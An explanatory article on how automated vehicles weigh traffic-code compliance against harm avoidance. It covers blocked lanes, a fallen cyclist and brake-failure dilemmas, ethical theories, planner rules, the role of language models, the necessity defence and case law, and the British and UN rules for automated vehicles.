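# Traffic law and harm minimisation in machine driving decisions

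## What is the conflict between traffic law and harm reduction?

An automated vehicle's software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The public expects the vehicle to obey the traffic code (the written rules of the road, such as signals, lane lines and speed limits) and to avoid hurting people. It can usually do both. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) divides the exceptions into cases where following a rule would stop the vehicle from protecting someone and cases where the vehicle owes care to several people and cannot protect them all.

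The following three cases range from a blocked lane to an unavoidable collision. In the first, a delivery van has stopped in the lane beside a solid line, and the vehicle behind it must either wait or illegally cross the line. In the second, a cyclist falls too close ahead for the vehicle to avoid a collision by braking alone, so it must cross a solid line to avoid one. In the third, the brakes fail, and the vehicle will hit someone whichever way it steers.

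### Common cases and rare ones

*An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) describes a truck blocking a lane while it unloads furniture, with a continuous line on one side of the lane and a pavement on the other. A human driver waits a while, checks that the opposite lane is empty, and crosses the line to pass the truck. Morignot and Nashashibi thought nobody would blame the driver for this. A computer-driven car that strictly obeys the traffic code waits until the truck leaves.

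General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) reported that the company's test cars used the opposing lane to pass something 422 times per 1,000 miles in San Francisco, or about once every 2.4 miles, and 17 times per 1,000 miles in the Phoenix suburbs. The San Francisco figure does not separate solid lines from broken ones, so it only hints at how often passing breaks a rule. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a director at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Ludwick pointed out that road rules can conflict, since a driver should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic. Waymo's taxis in service now go round a stopped delivery truck even when that means crossing the line.

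Whether crossing a double line to pass a double-parked vehicle breaks the traffic code depends on the place. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models know regional driving rules, summarises US markings as prohibiting drivers from crossing a double solid yellow line to pass, with an exception only for certain left turns. In the United Kingdom, a driver may cross the equivalent double white line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe, according to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021). Some codes also contain a general exception for obstructions, and D'Amato and colleagues think a developer may reasonably count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

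In the van case, the conflict is mostly between obeying the traffic code and saving time. Nobody is hurt if the vehicle waits, though a driverless car that waits too long becomes an obstruction itself. Crossing carries some risk. When Waymo's engineers extended the crash tests described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), they added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a box truck into the vehicle's path.

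The fallen cyclist is a rarer event, known mainly from single incidents. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes footage of a Waymo car swerving around a person who had fallen off a scooter into the road. A San Francisco incident, which The Washington Times (2024) dated to a Friday night in April 2024, came closer to the dilemma because the car crossed a double yellow line. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco Crash, Company Says* (2024) reported that a Waymo taxi with a passenger aboard was following a crowd on electric scooters and unicycles when it crossed the line and drove against the traffic for nearly two blocks. Waymo said the car had detected a risk that someone in the crowd had fallen and had pulled out when the opposing lane was clear, but conceded that it then stayed there longer than necessary. The company spoke only of a possible fall, so the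 car had crossed the line on a probability, and vehicles will have to make most such decisions on the same basis.

Brake failure that leaves no path free of people is rarer still. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimated in *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) that brake problems were the last failure before the crash in about 10,000 of 2.19 million cases, or roughly one in 200. The estimate drew on crashes investigated between 2005 and 2007. Its margin of error runs from about 3,000 to 16,000 cases, and investigators judged the vehicles mostly by looking at them from outside. For fatal crashes, *Passenger Vehicles in Fatal Crashes by Vehicle-Related Factors, 2018-2020*, from FMCSA, the US agency that oversees trucks and buses, lists brake faults for between 42 and 60 vehicles a year, about 0.1 per cent of those involved. Nearly all of these vehicles had human drivers. General Motors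 gave its automated cars duplicate braking hardware, which should make brake failure less common in them. These figures also include brake failures in which the vehicle could have taken a path free of people, so they don't measure how often a dilemma occurs.

This last case has nonetheless drawn much of the attention because it resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts that automated vehicles may face such a choice exceedingly rarely, but argues that their software still needs a response ready. Fleet size gives that argument some force. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so an event that occurs once in ten million miles would already have happened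 to them about 27 times.

Others focus on ordinary driving. Goodall points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and driving always involves some. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) gave 18 specialists a non-emergency case. An automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double solid yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty for now, and the passenger has a meeting to reach. The specialists consistently put safety first and treated compliance with the traffic code as flexible, depending on the context.

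### Two meanings of "legal compliance"

In discussions of these cases, "legal compliance" can mean that the vehicle itself obeys traffic law by keeping behind the line, stopping at the signal and staying under the limit. It can also mean that the people at risk obey the law, for example that a pedestrian stepped out on green rather than red. The van case involves only the vehicle's obedience. Brake-failure stories often depend on the pedestrians' conduct, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom an automated vehicle with failed brakes should spare, varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, among other features.

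Obeying traffic law and reducing harm can require different actions. Suppose a vehicle's brakes fail on a two-way street with a solid centre line. A cyclist is riding lawfully ahead in its lane, and a pedestrian is crossing against a red signal on the other side of the line. The vehicle can stay in its lane, as the law requires, and hit the cyclist, or cross the line illegally and hit the pedestrian. An instruction to give priority to the law doesn't settle the choice, because it could mean that the vehicle should obey the law itself, which favours staying, or that it should protect the person who is obeying the law, which favours crossing. If the cyclist and the pedestrian swapped positions, both readings would favour staying.

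Someone who would spare the lawful cyclist is judging who has the better claim to protection. That person may or may not want cars to break rules to save lives. A driver still has responsibilities when a pedestrian breaks the law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which US states base their own codes, requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, regardless of the code's other provisions.

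### Three ethical views of the fallen cyclist

Arguments about what the vehicle should do draw on older positions in moral philosophy. The cyclist case distinguishes these positions most clearly because obeying the traffic rule there conflicts with reducing injury.

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to its outcomes. Under utilitarianism, its best-known form, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. A consequentialist compares the expected harm of each action. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking in the lane leaves a 60 per cent chance of injuring the cyclist, while crossing into a visibly empty lane leaves a 2 per cent chance of a head-on crash that would injure three people. Staying gives 0.6 expected injuries and crossing gives 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so the vehicle should cross. If a bend hides the opposite lane and the chance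 of a head-on crash is 30 per cent, crossing gives 0.9 expected injuries, so the vehicle should stay and brake. The painted line matters in this calculation only through its effects, such as oncoming drivers' confidence that nobody will cross it.

Deontology is the view that some duties and rights bind whatever the outcome. Whether it requires a vehicle to obey the traffic code depends on which duties a person takes to be binding. Someone who thought that a driver must never break the law would have the vehicle stay in its lane and brake. D'Amato and colleagues start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users. They forbid the vehicle to breach that duty towards one person to resolve a conflict with another. Under their principle, the vehicle crosses into the opposite lane to avoid the cyclist if that lane is empty. They expect the law to excuse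 this under necessity, the defence that breaking a rule was needed to prevent a greater harm. The vehicle does not swerve into an oncoming motorcyclist, even if the cyclist is likely to die and the motorcyclist would probably suffer only a broken leg.

According to rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally followed. In the cyclist case, this means choosing an instruction for every vehicle rather than judging this one swerve. "Never cross a solid line" makes vehicles predictable but keeps this one on course to hit the cyclist. "Cross whenever the software expects less harm" would save the cyclist, but it would also send vehicles into the opposite lane whenever the software wrongly predicted that crossing would reduce harm. It would probably be better than either rule to let vehicles cross only when a collision is imminent, braking cannot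 prevent it and the opposite lane is visibly clear. Under that rule, the vehicle would cross to avoid the cyclist.

This way of thinking suits the subject because a developer is choosing a policy. Suryana and colleagues observe that human drivers settle such trade-offs intuitively, case by case, whereas automated vehicles need them encoded systematically across the whole fleet. An existing example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about distances and responses that its designers at Mobileye intended to prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. D'Amato and colleagues call it a more deontological approach because it limits what the vehicle is responsible for. However, the rules are justified by the result of everyone following them, which is a rule consequentialist justification.

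### Planners and language models

Any of these views can affect driving only through the planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Other software first combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a model of the surroundings. Using that model and predictions of what other road users will do, the planner works out possible paths, generally over about the next ten seconds, and selects the one that best meets its criteria. It then determines the steering, braking and acceleration needed to follow that path. This process repeats continually; General Motors reported in 2018 that its cars calculated their paths ten times a second.

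D'Amato and colleagues explain that the criteria can be hard constraints, which rule a path out, or costs, which make a path less attractive but leave it available. In the cyclist case, if the solid line is a hard constraint, the planner discards the path around the cyclist before comparing any injuries. If the line is a cost, the planner can cross it to save the cyclist, but with badly chosen weights it may also cross it to spare a passenger a half-minute wait behind a van. Rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority, are one attempt to avoid this problem.

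Some newer driving systems also use a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to interpret and produce language. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* how multimodal versions add an encoder that converts images or video into a form the language model can process together with words. Such a model can answer questions about a street scene.

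Language models are used in driving in three ways, the most direct of which is choosing manoeuvres. In an example from *DriveFoundry* (2026), a parked service van narrows the street. The reasoning, given in a short passage, is that clearance is reduced, so the vehicle should move slightly away from the parked vehicles and check for oncoming traffic and pedestrians. The decision follows in a fixed vocabulary: nudge left within the lane, and pass. Further questions cover what might go wrong, such as an oncoming car leaving the vehicle without enough room halfway through the pass.

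A language model can also interpret traffic law for another system. In one method that Karim and colleagues review, software finds the relevant passage in a database of regulations and adds it to the question, so that the model uses the current text instead of relying on its training data. In another, the model translates a rule from ordinary language into a formal statement that a computer can check. Errors in interpretation can be hard to notice. If a model applied the British rule about stationary vehicles on an American street, it would give the planner a permission that may not exist in the local code.

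Finally, researchers describe a situation to a language model, such as the failed brakes or the fallen cyclist, and ask what the car should do. The model's answer doesn't control a vehicle, and the description usually supplies facts that a car on the road would have to estimate, such as who will be hit and whether they will survive. A model that recommends crossing the line for the cyclist in a written answer might choose differently if it had only camera images and a fraction of a second to respond.

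## When does the law excuse breaking a traffic rule?

A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist breaks the traffic code, but it may still be driving lawfully. The code is only one part of the law on driving. Courts also apply the duty of care, the general defences of criminal law and their own earlier decisions, and police officers decide which violations to pursue. D'Amato and colleagues think this wider law already resolves the conflicts between traffic rules and people's safety through exceptions written into the code, the general duty of care and the necessity defence.

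### Exceptions and the duty of care

Some traffic rules contain their own exceptions. The Uniform Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop in an intersection or on a crosswalk, except "when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic". A car that stops in an intersection because a lorry has cut in front of it has not broken this rule, so no defence is needed.

Other rules have flexible wording. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable", and Texas uses almost the same phrase. D'Amato and colleagues cite *Leming v. Texas* (2016), in which the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals said that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. This is close to the fallen cyclist example, but the case concerned the general requirement to keep to a lane, whereas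 a separate rule usually prohibits crossing a double yellow line. The ruling also binds only Texas courts. Few traffic violations reach an appeal court, so a developer will often find no decision on the situation at hand. Some existing decisions are strict. A Florida court, for example, held that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

The duty of care applies in addition to the specific rules. The Uniform Vehicle Code's due-care clause, which applies "notwithstanding other provisions", protects cyclists as well as pedestrians. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes a driver's duty towards pedestrians in the United Kingdom as asymmetrical, because the driver has to anticipate other people's behaviour and proceed defensively.

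The duty of care can even favour crossing a painted line when a traffic rule forbids it. California's standard civil jury instructions draw on *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles* (1959), under which ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Staying behind the line and hitting the cyclist could therefore be negligent if the next lane was empty.

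### The necessity defence

A driver who has plainly broken a rule, and to whom no exception applies, can still plead necessity, which means admitting the violation but arguing that there was no reasonable alternative. The details vary between US states. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues use as their model, the defendant must have reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and must not have intentionally caused it. It must have posed a real and imminent threat of significant harm to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must have committed the offence in order to avoid the danger or emergency, and must have had no other reasonable way to avoid it. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused.

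Swerving around the fallen cyclist easily meets these conditions if the opposite lane is visibly clear, because the driver does nothing worse than cross a line. If a bend hides the lane, the driver can't show what harm the swerve was likely to cause, and a court may treat it as negligent instead of necessary. The delivery van case doesn't meet the conditions, because being late for a meeting isn't a significant harm in this sense and waiting is a reasonable alternative.

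Courts can reject a necessity defence when the driver had a lawful alternative. *People v. Morris*, a 1987 decision of the Appellate Department of the Superior Court of California, concerned a man who rode a motorcycle through Ventura in 1985. He ran a red light and a stop sign, overtook other traffic in the bicycle lane and pulled away from a police officer who was driving at about 70 miles an hour. He testified that he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage at home. The jury convicted him of reckless driving. On appeal, the judges held that he had not been entitled to argue necessity, because the person in need was not on the motorcycle and he could have telephoned for help.

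D'Amato and colleagues cite *Morris* as evidence that avoiding human harm can excuse reckless driving. They quote the judge's remark that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". But the remark was an aside about drivers who are in medical danger or have passengers who are, and the court upheld the conviction. *Morris* is better authority for the rule that a reasonable lawful alternative defeats the defence.

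Running a red light to reach a hospital raises a similar problem. D'Amato and colleagues report that case law permits this, citing Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). Prakken, a researcher on computer models of legal reasoning, does say that Dutch law would allow a driver to pass a red light safely to get a wounded person to hospital, but he cites no court decision. He relies on a general principle that a person may violate a criminal provision when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

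It is therefore unclear whether the law would excuse a driverless taxi for breaking a traffic rule when its passenger collapses. The aside in *Morris* favours a driver with a sick passenger, but the taxi can call an ambulance, and a court might regard that as the reasonable alternative.

### Three ranked rules for an automated vehicle

D'Amato and colleagues turned this body of law into instructions for a vehicle. D'Amato was a senior manager of autonomous vehicle systems engineering at Ford, according to Stanford, and his co-author Chris Gerdes is an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering there. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that the work, done with collaborators at Ford, began with the carmaker's policy of always following the law and the question of whether it applied to automated driving. Their answer has three rules, in order of priority:

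1. The vehicle keeps a strict duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. The vehicle actively avoids harm. It sets aside a provision of the traffic code when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, the vehicle predicts greater harm from obeying, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to another road user.
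3. In all other cases, the vehicle follows the traffic code. It obeys explicit rules as written. Where the wording calls for judgement, as in "when safe to do so", it may choose a manoeuvre that keeps itself or others moving, provided that the risk is not unreasonable.

The planner applies these rules using distances around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest gap to another road user that satisfies the duty, and it can vary with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. The collision envelope is nominally zero, with an allowance for sensor error. A collision counts as imminent only when the planner predicts that another road user will enter the collision envelope. If another road user enters only the duty-of-care envelope, the car has to restore the gap without breaking the traffic code.

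In the cyclist case, the planner first looks for a path that avoids the collision, keeps the required gap to everyone and obeys the code. If no such path exists, it accepts a smaller gap to the cyclist but to nobody else. If that fails too, it may consider crossing the line. The path must still keep everyone else outside the duty-of-care envelope, and it must end with the car either obeying the code again or in a minimal-risk state, which is a safe stop for when the car cannot or may not continue. This last requirement prevents a swerve that only delays a crash until after the ten seconds or so that the planner looks ahead. An oncoming motorcyclist rules out crossing the line, so the car stays on its own side and brakes and steers as hard as it can.

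The paper contains no example of brake failure, and its instructions for a faulty vehicle deal with sensors that no longer detect the surroundings. The same steps can be applied to brake failure. Suppose the brakes fail as the car approaches five people crossing its lane, and one person is standing on the far side of the solid line. The car may cross the line if it can pass that person at the required distance. If the only path across the line would hit that person, the car has to stay in its lane and use whatever steering and slowing it has left, even if it will probably hit all five.

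D'Amato and colleagues give a legal and a moral reason for this result. They found nothing in the traffic code or in appeal decisions that obliges a driver to consider the total effect of a crash on society. The law does require care towards each road user, and they interpret this strictly, so a benefit to five people can't cancel the duty to a sixth. People who are driving or walking lawfully can then expect that no vehicle will hit them to save somebody else. Gerdes also gave Stanford HAI practical reasons: nobody can reliably predict the injuries from a particular impact, and a manufacturer that designed a car to take one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

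The moral argument is weaker in the brake-failure case than in the cyclist case. Gerdes explains that the car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. But the car's brake failure created this conflict, and the five people in the crossing are as innocent as the person across the line. Under the rule, the car hits the five only because they are in its current lane. It owes all six a duty of care, whether or not they are crossing legally. The rule limits the number of people involved in a crash when swerving would add victims, but in this example it leads to more victims.

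The treatment of property also needs clarifying. Under one statement of its task, the planner may not bring other "actors and/or objects" into the duty-of-care envelope, so a car could not scrape a fence to save a cyclist's life. The instructions for an imminent collision mention only actors. This narrower wording fits the necessity defence better, because damage to a fence is less serious than a death.

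The rules are stricter than the law in that they permit a violation only to deal with an imminent collision. The taxi with the collapsed passenger would therefore have to wait at the red light, even if a court would have excused a human driver for going through it.

### Do legal and ethical demands coincide?

Prakken argues most directly that a developer hardly needs a separate theory of ethics if the law already contains the right exceptions. The argument is based on a close study of Dutch traffic law, whose main sources are the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and more detailed regulations from 1990, which the Act outranks.

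Most of the detailed rules are precise, and many have explicit exceptions. For example, drivers must keep as far right as possible, but not in a motorway traffic jam. The regulations also set out which instruction prevails when two conflict. Traffic lights override signs about giving way, and a police officer's directions override both signs and rules. A driver must therefore stop on a junction if an officer tells them to, despite the rule against blocking it. Courts have settled some questions that the regulations leave open. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the duty to give way while reversing, turning or changing lanes overrides all other priority rules.

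Vague terms cause more trouble for software. A driver may use the motorway shoulder only in an emergency, and must stop at a yellow light unless the car is too close to stop reasonably. The broadest wording is in Article 5 of the Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic on the road, or to risk doing either. Prakken reads it as an implicit exception to every detailed rule, so that a rule does not apply when following it would create danger. On this reading, a driver who swerved to avoid the fallen cyclist would not need the necessity defence, provided the swerve endangered nobody else. Article 5 also limits how cautiously a car may drive. Californian police once stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue at 24 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone, and Prakken thinks the same driving would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands.

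He concludes that the legal and ethical requirements for automated vehicles "almost completely coincide", because traffic ethics and traffic law both serve safety and efficiency. Good ethical reasons for breaking a rule will usually fall under a general legal exception. The case of the fallen cyclist supports his conclusion, and so does the case of the wounded passenger if Prakken is right about the Dutch principle.

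The delivery van example supports him less well. One of Prakken's examples of illegal but socially acceptable behaviour is passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is prohibited, when nothing is coming the other way. He therefore describes good driving as guided by rules that social conventions and common sense sometimes override. In such cases the law and common morality differ, though the ban on impeding traffic might bring them into agreement once a queue has formed. D'Amato and colleagues would have the car obey an explicit prohibition here. A developer who thinks that a rule impedes traffic without making anyone safer should raise it with the regulator.

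A person can also be legally liable for injuries without being morally to blame. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning an event outside the owner's control. Courts rarely accept this defence. A technical defect doesn't count, and neither does a cyclist riding without lights, so an owner whose brakes failed without warning would have to pay even if nobody thought the owner had done wrong. In Florida, by contrast, a mechanical failure can rebut the presumption that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. The gap between liability and blame is only a small difficulty for Prakken, who is mainly interested in how the vehicle should drive. He concludes from the liability rules that it should do everything reasonable to avoid collisions and should anticipate other people's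 mistakes, which is also good ethical advice.

Prakken's claim is hardest to assess where a collision is unavoidable. Safety and efficiency are goals for traffic as a whole, and they don't determine who should be hurt when somebody must be. The closest Dutch case he found involved a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious harm to himself. That ruling excuses a person's instinct for self-preservation, which an empty car does not have. Prakken replies that such dilemmas hardly ever come before the courts and that developers should concentrate on driving carefully enough to avoid them. This advice is sensible, but his claim, though well supported for ordinary driving, remains almost untested for dilemmas.

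### Life against life

Courts outside traffic law have had to decide whether necessity can justify killing one person to save others. The best-known English case is *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, from 1884. Two sailors were adrift in an open boat with another man and a 17-year-old boy, Richard Parker. On the twentieth day, with no food or water left, the two sailors killed Parker, who was already very weak, and all three men ate his flesh. A ship rescued them four days later. The court convicted both sailors of murder, holding that a man who kills another to eat him is guilty even if he reasonably believes that this is his only chance of survival. The judges sentenced them to death, but the sailors served only six months in prison after the Crown intervened, according to e-lawresources' *R v Dudley and Stephens*.

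English law is no longer quite so absolute. In *Re A*, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, and one of the judges explicitly relied on necessity. The circumstances were very unusual. Without surgery, both girls would have died within months because the weaker one depended on her sister's body, and a court approved the operation beforehand.

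Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) point out in *Human Realignment* that jurisdictions differ on the question. They contrast *Dudley and Stephens* with the American case *United States v. Holmes* (1842), in which the court accepted that instant and overwhelming danger could justify taking an innocent life. The jury still convicted the sailor on trial of manslaughter for throwing passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat.

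The German position is among the firmest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament authorised the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on two grounds, the federal government's powers over the armed forces and human dignity. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), killing the innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as "mere objects" of a rescue operation. It made no difference that they would probably die anyway, and the court called it an unrealistic fiction that passengers consent to this when they board. Shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers would have been compatible with the right to life, because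 they were responsible for the danger and could end it by giving up their plan.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, gives reasons for caution about applying this ruling directly to the car with failed brakes. A missile strike almost certainly kills the passengers, whereas a swerve changes several people's chances of injury. Road users also share a risk in a way that airline passengers and people on the ground do not. Before any accident, no road user knows whether they will be in the larger group or the smaller one, so each has some reason to accept a policy that saves more people.

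Kirchmair finds some support in *Finogenov*, a European Court of Human Rights case about a siege in a Moscow theatre. The authorities pumped in a gas that endangered both the hostages and the terrorists. The court accepted its use, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages, whereas a swerve towards a bystander is not meant to rescue the bystander.

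These decisions make it risky for a company to assume that necessity would justify steering into one person to save five. None of them concerned a vehicle whose designers wanted to lower the expected number of deaths across all road users. D'Amato and colleagues' ban on such a swerve is therefore a cautious reading of the law, and no court has confirmed it for automated vehicles.

### Judging afterwards and deciding beforehand

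Another objection to taking any instructions from case law is that a court decides on necessity after the event and on the facts of one case, whereas a developer has to decide in advance for every case of a certain kind. Kirchmair quotes the ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017. The commission accepted that a driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but might not be culpable, and it warned that such retrospective judgements cannot readily become general rules for programming.

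In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could no longer stop and could only choose, by steering, which person to kill. Kohler wrote that the law should "certainly not" punish the driver. As Kirchmair observes, Kohler's answer settles only whether to punish someone after an emergency. It doesn't follow that a car should be designed to steer the same way.

Lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. A justification makes an otherwise wrongful act right in the circumstances. An excuse leaves the act wrong but clears the person of blame, often because panic or pressure left little room for choice. An engineer who writes a collision policy months in advance is under no such pressure and can hardly claim an excuse. A developer also cannot count on the kind of mercy that the Crown showed Dudley and Stephens, so the policy itself has to be justified.

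Much of the law can still be applied when decisions are programmed in advance. Legislators already write exceptions and priority rules ahead of time, and software can follow them, although Prakken warns that it would still need a workable standard for terms like "emergency". The necessity defence also depends less on hindsight than it seems to. Florida's test begins with what the defendant reasonably believed, so a court would ask whether the car's prediction was reasonable given what its sensors had detected, and a log could help the court decide. D'Amato and colleagues make the balance of harms easier to program by replacing it with the simpler question of whether the manoeuvre would avoid the collision without breaching the duty of care to anyone else.

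Sartor and colleagues keep the two kinds of decision separate. In their simulation of British road junctions, the vehicles follow rules the designers fixed in advance. A monitor, standing in for a camera or a police officer, records possible violations, and a separate program decides whether they were excusable. The program penalises a car that runs a red light and clears an ambulance that does the same. This shows that software can distinguish excusable violations from punishable ones. But the designers wrote the ambulance exception beforehand, so the simulation doesn't test how software would handle an excuse nobody foresaw, which is where a human judge is most useful.

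The requirement that there be no reasonable alternative may be the hardest for a company to meet. The judges in *Morris* looked back over a few minutes and found that a telephone had been available. For a company's software, a court could examine years of design decisions and ask why the car was following the cyclist so closely, or why it had no backup brakes. D'Amato and colleagues accept that a vehicle which created its own emergency may be unable to claim necessity. They still want it to cross the line to avoid hitting the cyclist, so a developer who follows their advice will sometimes program a car to break a rule knowing that the defence may fail.

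Scholars disagree about whether the necessity doctrine can guide developers when every option puts lives at risk. Keeling argues in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that a proposal to base the car's programming on the doctrine fails in its aim of winning agreement from people who disagree about when harm is justified. Kirchmair thinks legislators should decide, because any policy, including never swerving, needs a justification, and manufacturers have no authority to make such choices for everyone else. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics but leaves open whether it may consider the number of lives at risk.

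## What do regulators require, and what happens when driverless cars break the rules?

Britain, Germany and California have passed laws on automated vehicles, and a United Nations forum has agreed a regulation that many other countries will be able to use. All four require the vehicle to obey traffic law, but they differ on what it should do when obeying would leave it stuck behind a van or would injure someone.

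### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test before the government can authorise it. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the two parts of the test. The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally".

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so a car that very rarely broke a rule could still pass. This tolerance concerns only how often violations happen, and doesn't help a developer decide which rules the car should break or when.

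The transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging whether a vehicle can travel safely. The department published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026. Under the first, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic laws and follow the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. This covers speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions such as diversions. The principle contains no exception for emergencies or obstructions.

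The first principle does, however, refer to existing traffic law, including its exceptions. British regulations let a driver cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle or avoid an accident. A car that crossed them to get round a delivery van or a fallen cyclist would therefore comply with the principle.

The missing exception matters more at a red light. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind an automated vehicle waiting at the signal, and the vehicle can only let it through by crossing the stop line. The Highway Code tells drivers to make way for emergency vehicles while still obeying all traffic signs, so under the first principle the vehicle stays where it is.

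Other principles in the draft may favour moving. Under the third, a vehicle should take "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". Under the sixth, it should seek to minimise the potential for harm when a safety risk arises, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The eighth requires safe interaction with the emergency services. The department doesn't rank the ten principles. They guide a minister's decision and aren't separate offences, so a minister could authorise a car that edges over the line for an ambulance, but a developer can't rely on getting that authorisation.

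The department also listed the ideas it had considered and left out, including explainability, resistance to cyberattack, seat-belt checks, passenger wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with accident investigators. It thinks other parts of the regulatory scheme should deal with most of these. The list doesn't include a principle on when to break a traffic rule, so the department seems not to have considered one. The nearest suggestion came from respondents to an earlier call for evidence, who mentioned "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a desirable behaviour, but the department didn't turn that into a principle of its own.

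Under the tenth principle, if a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to traffic rules. This could affect cars that learn by imitating people. Many drivers break minor rules when the road is empty, and a developer whose software learned to do the same would find it hard to defend this by pointing to other drivers.

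The draft sets the overall standard as that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The department regards this as higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but expects too few automated vehicles on British roads in the near future to produce statistically useful results. Officials will therefore judge a vehicle mainly by how it behaves.

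These principles are not yet final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Department for Transport, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026), and the government does not appear to have published its response. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

### The United Nations regulation

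The British standard is deliberately similar to the one in a new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Draft UN Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. In a formal notice, the United Nations (2026) announced that the secretary-general had received the draft on 28 July. Under the underlying treaty, the regulation counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of the notice, so it could take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

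The forum prepared two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, explains that the version for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and others becomes binding once a country applies it. Those countries also recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate agreement, under which the text is only a template that each government may turn into domestic rules. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems.

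Under the regulation, a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The manufacturer demonstrates this with a safety case rather than by passing a fixed set of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Regulators examine this argument and the company's safety management. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report significant safety events. The cars must also carry a data recorder (UN News, 2026), so investigators should be able to check what a car detected before it swerved.

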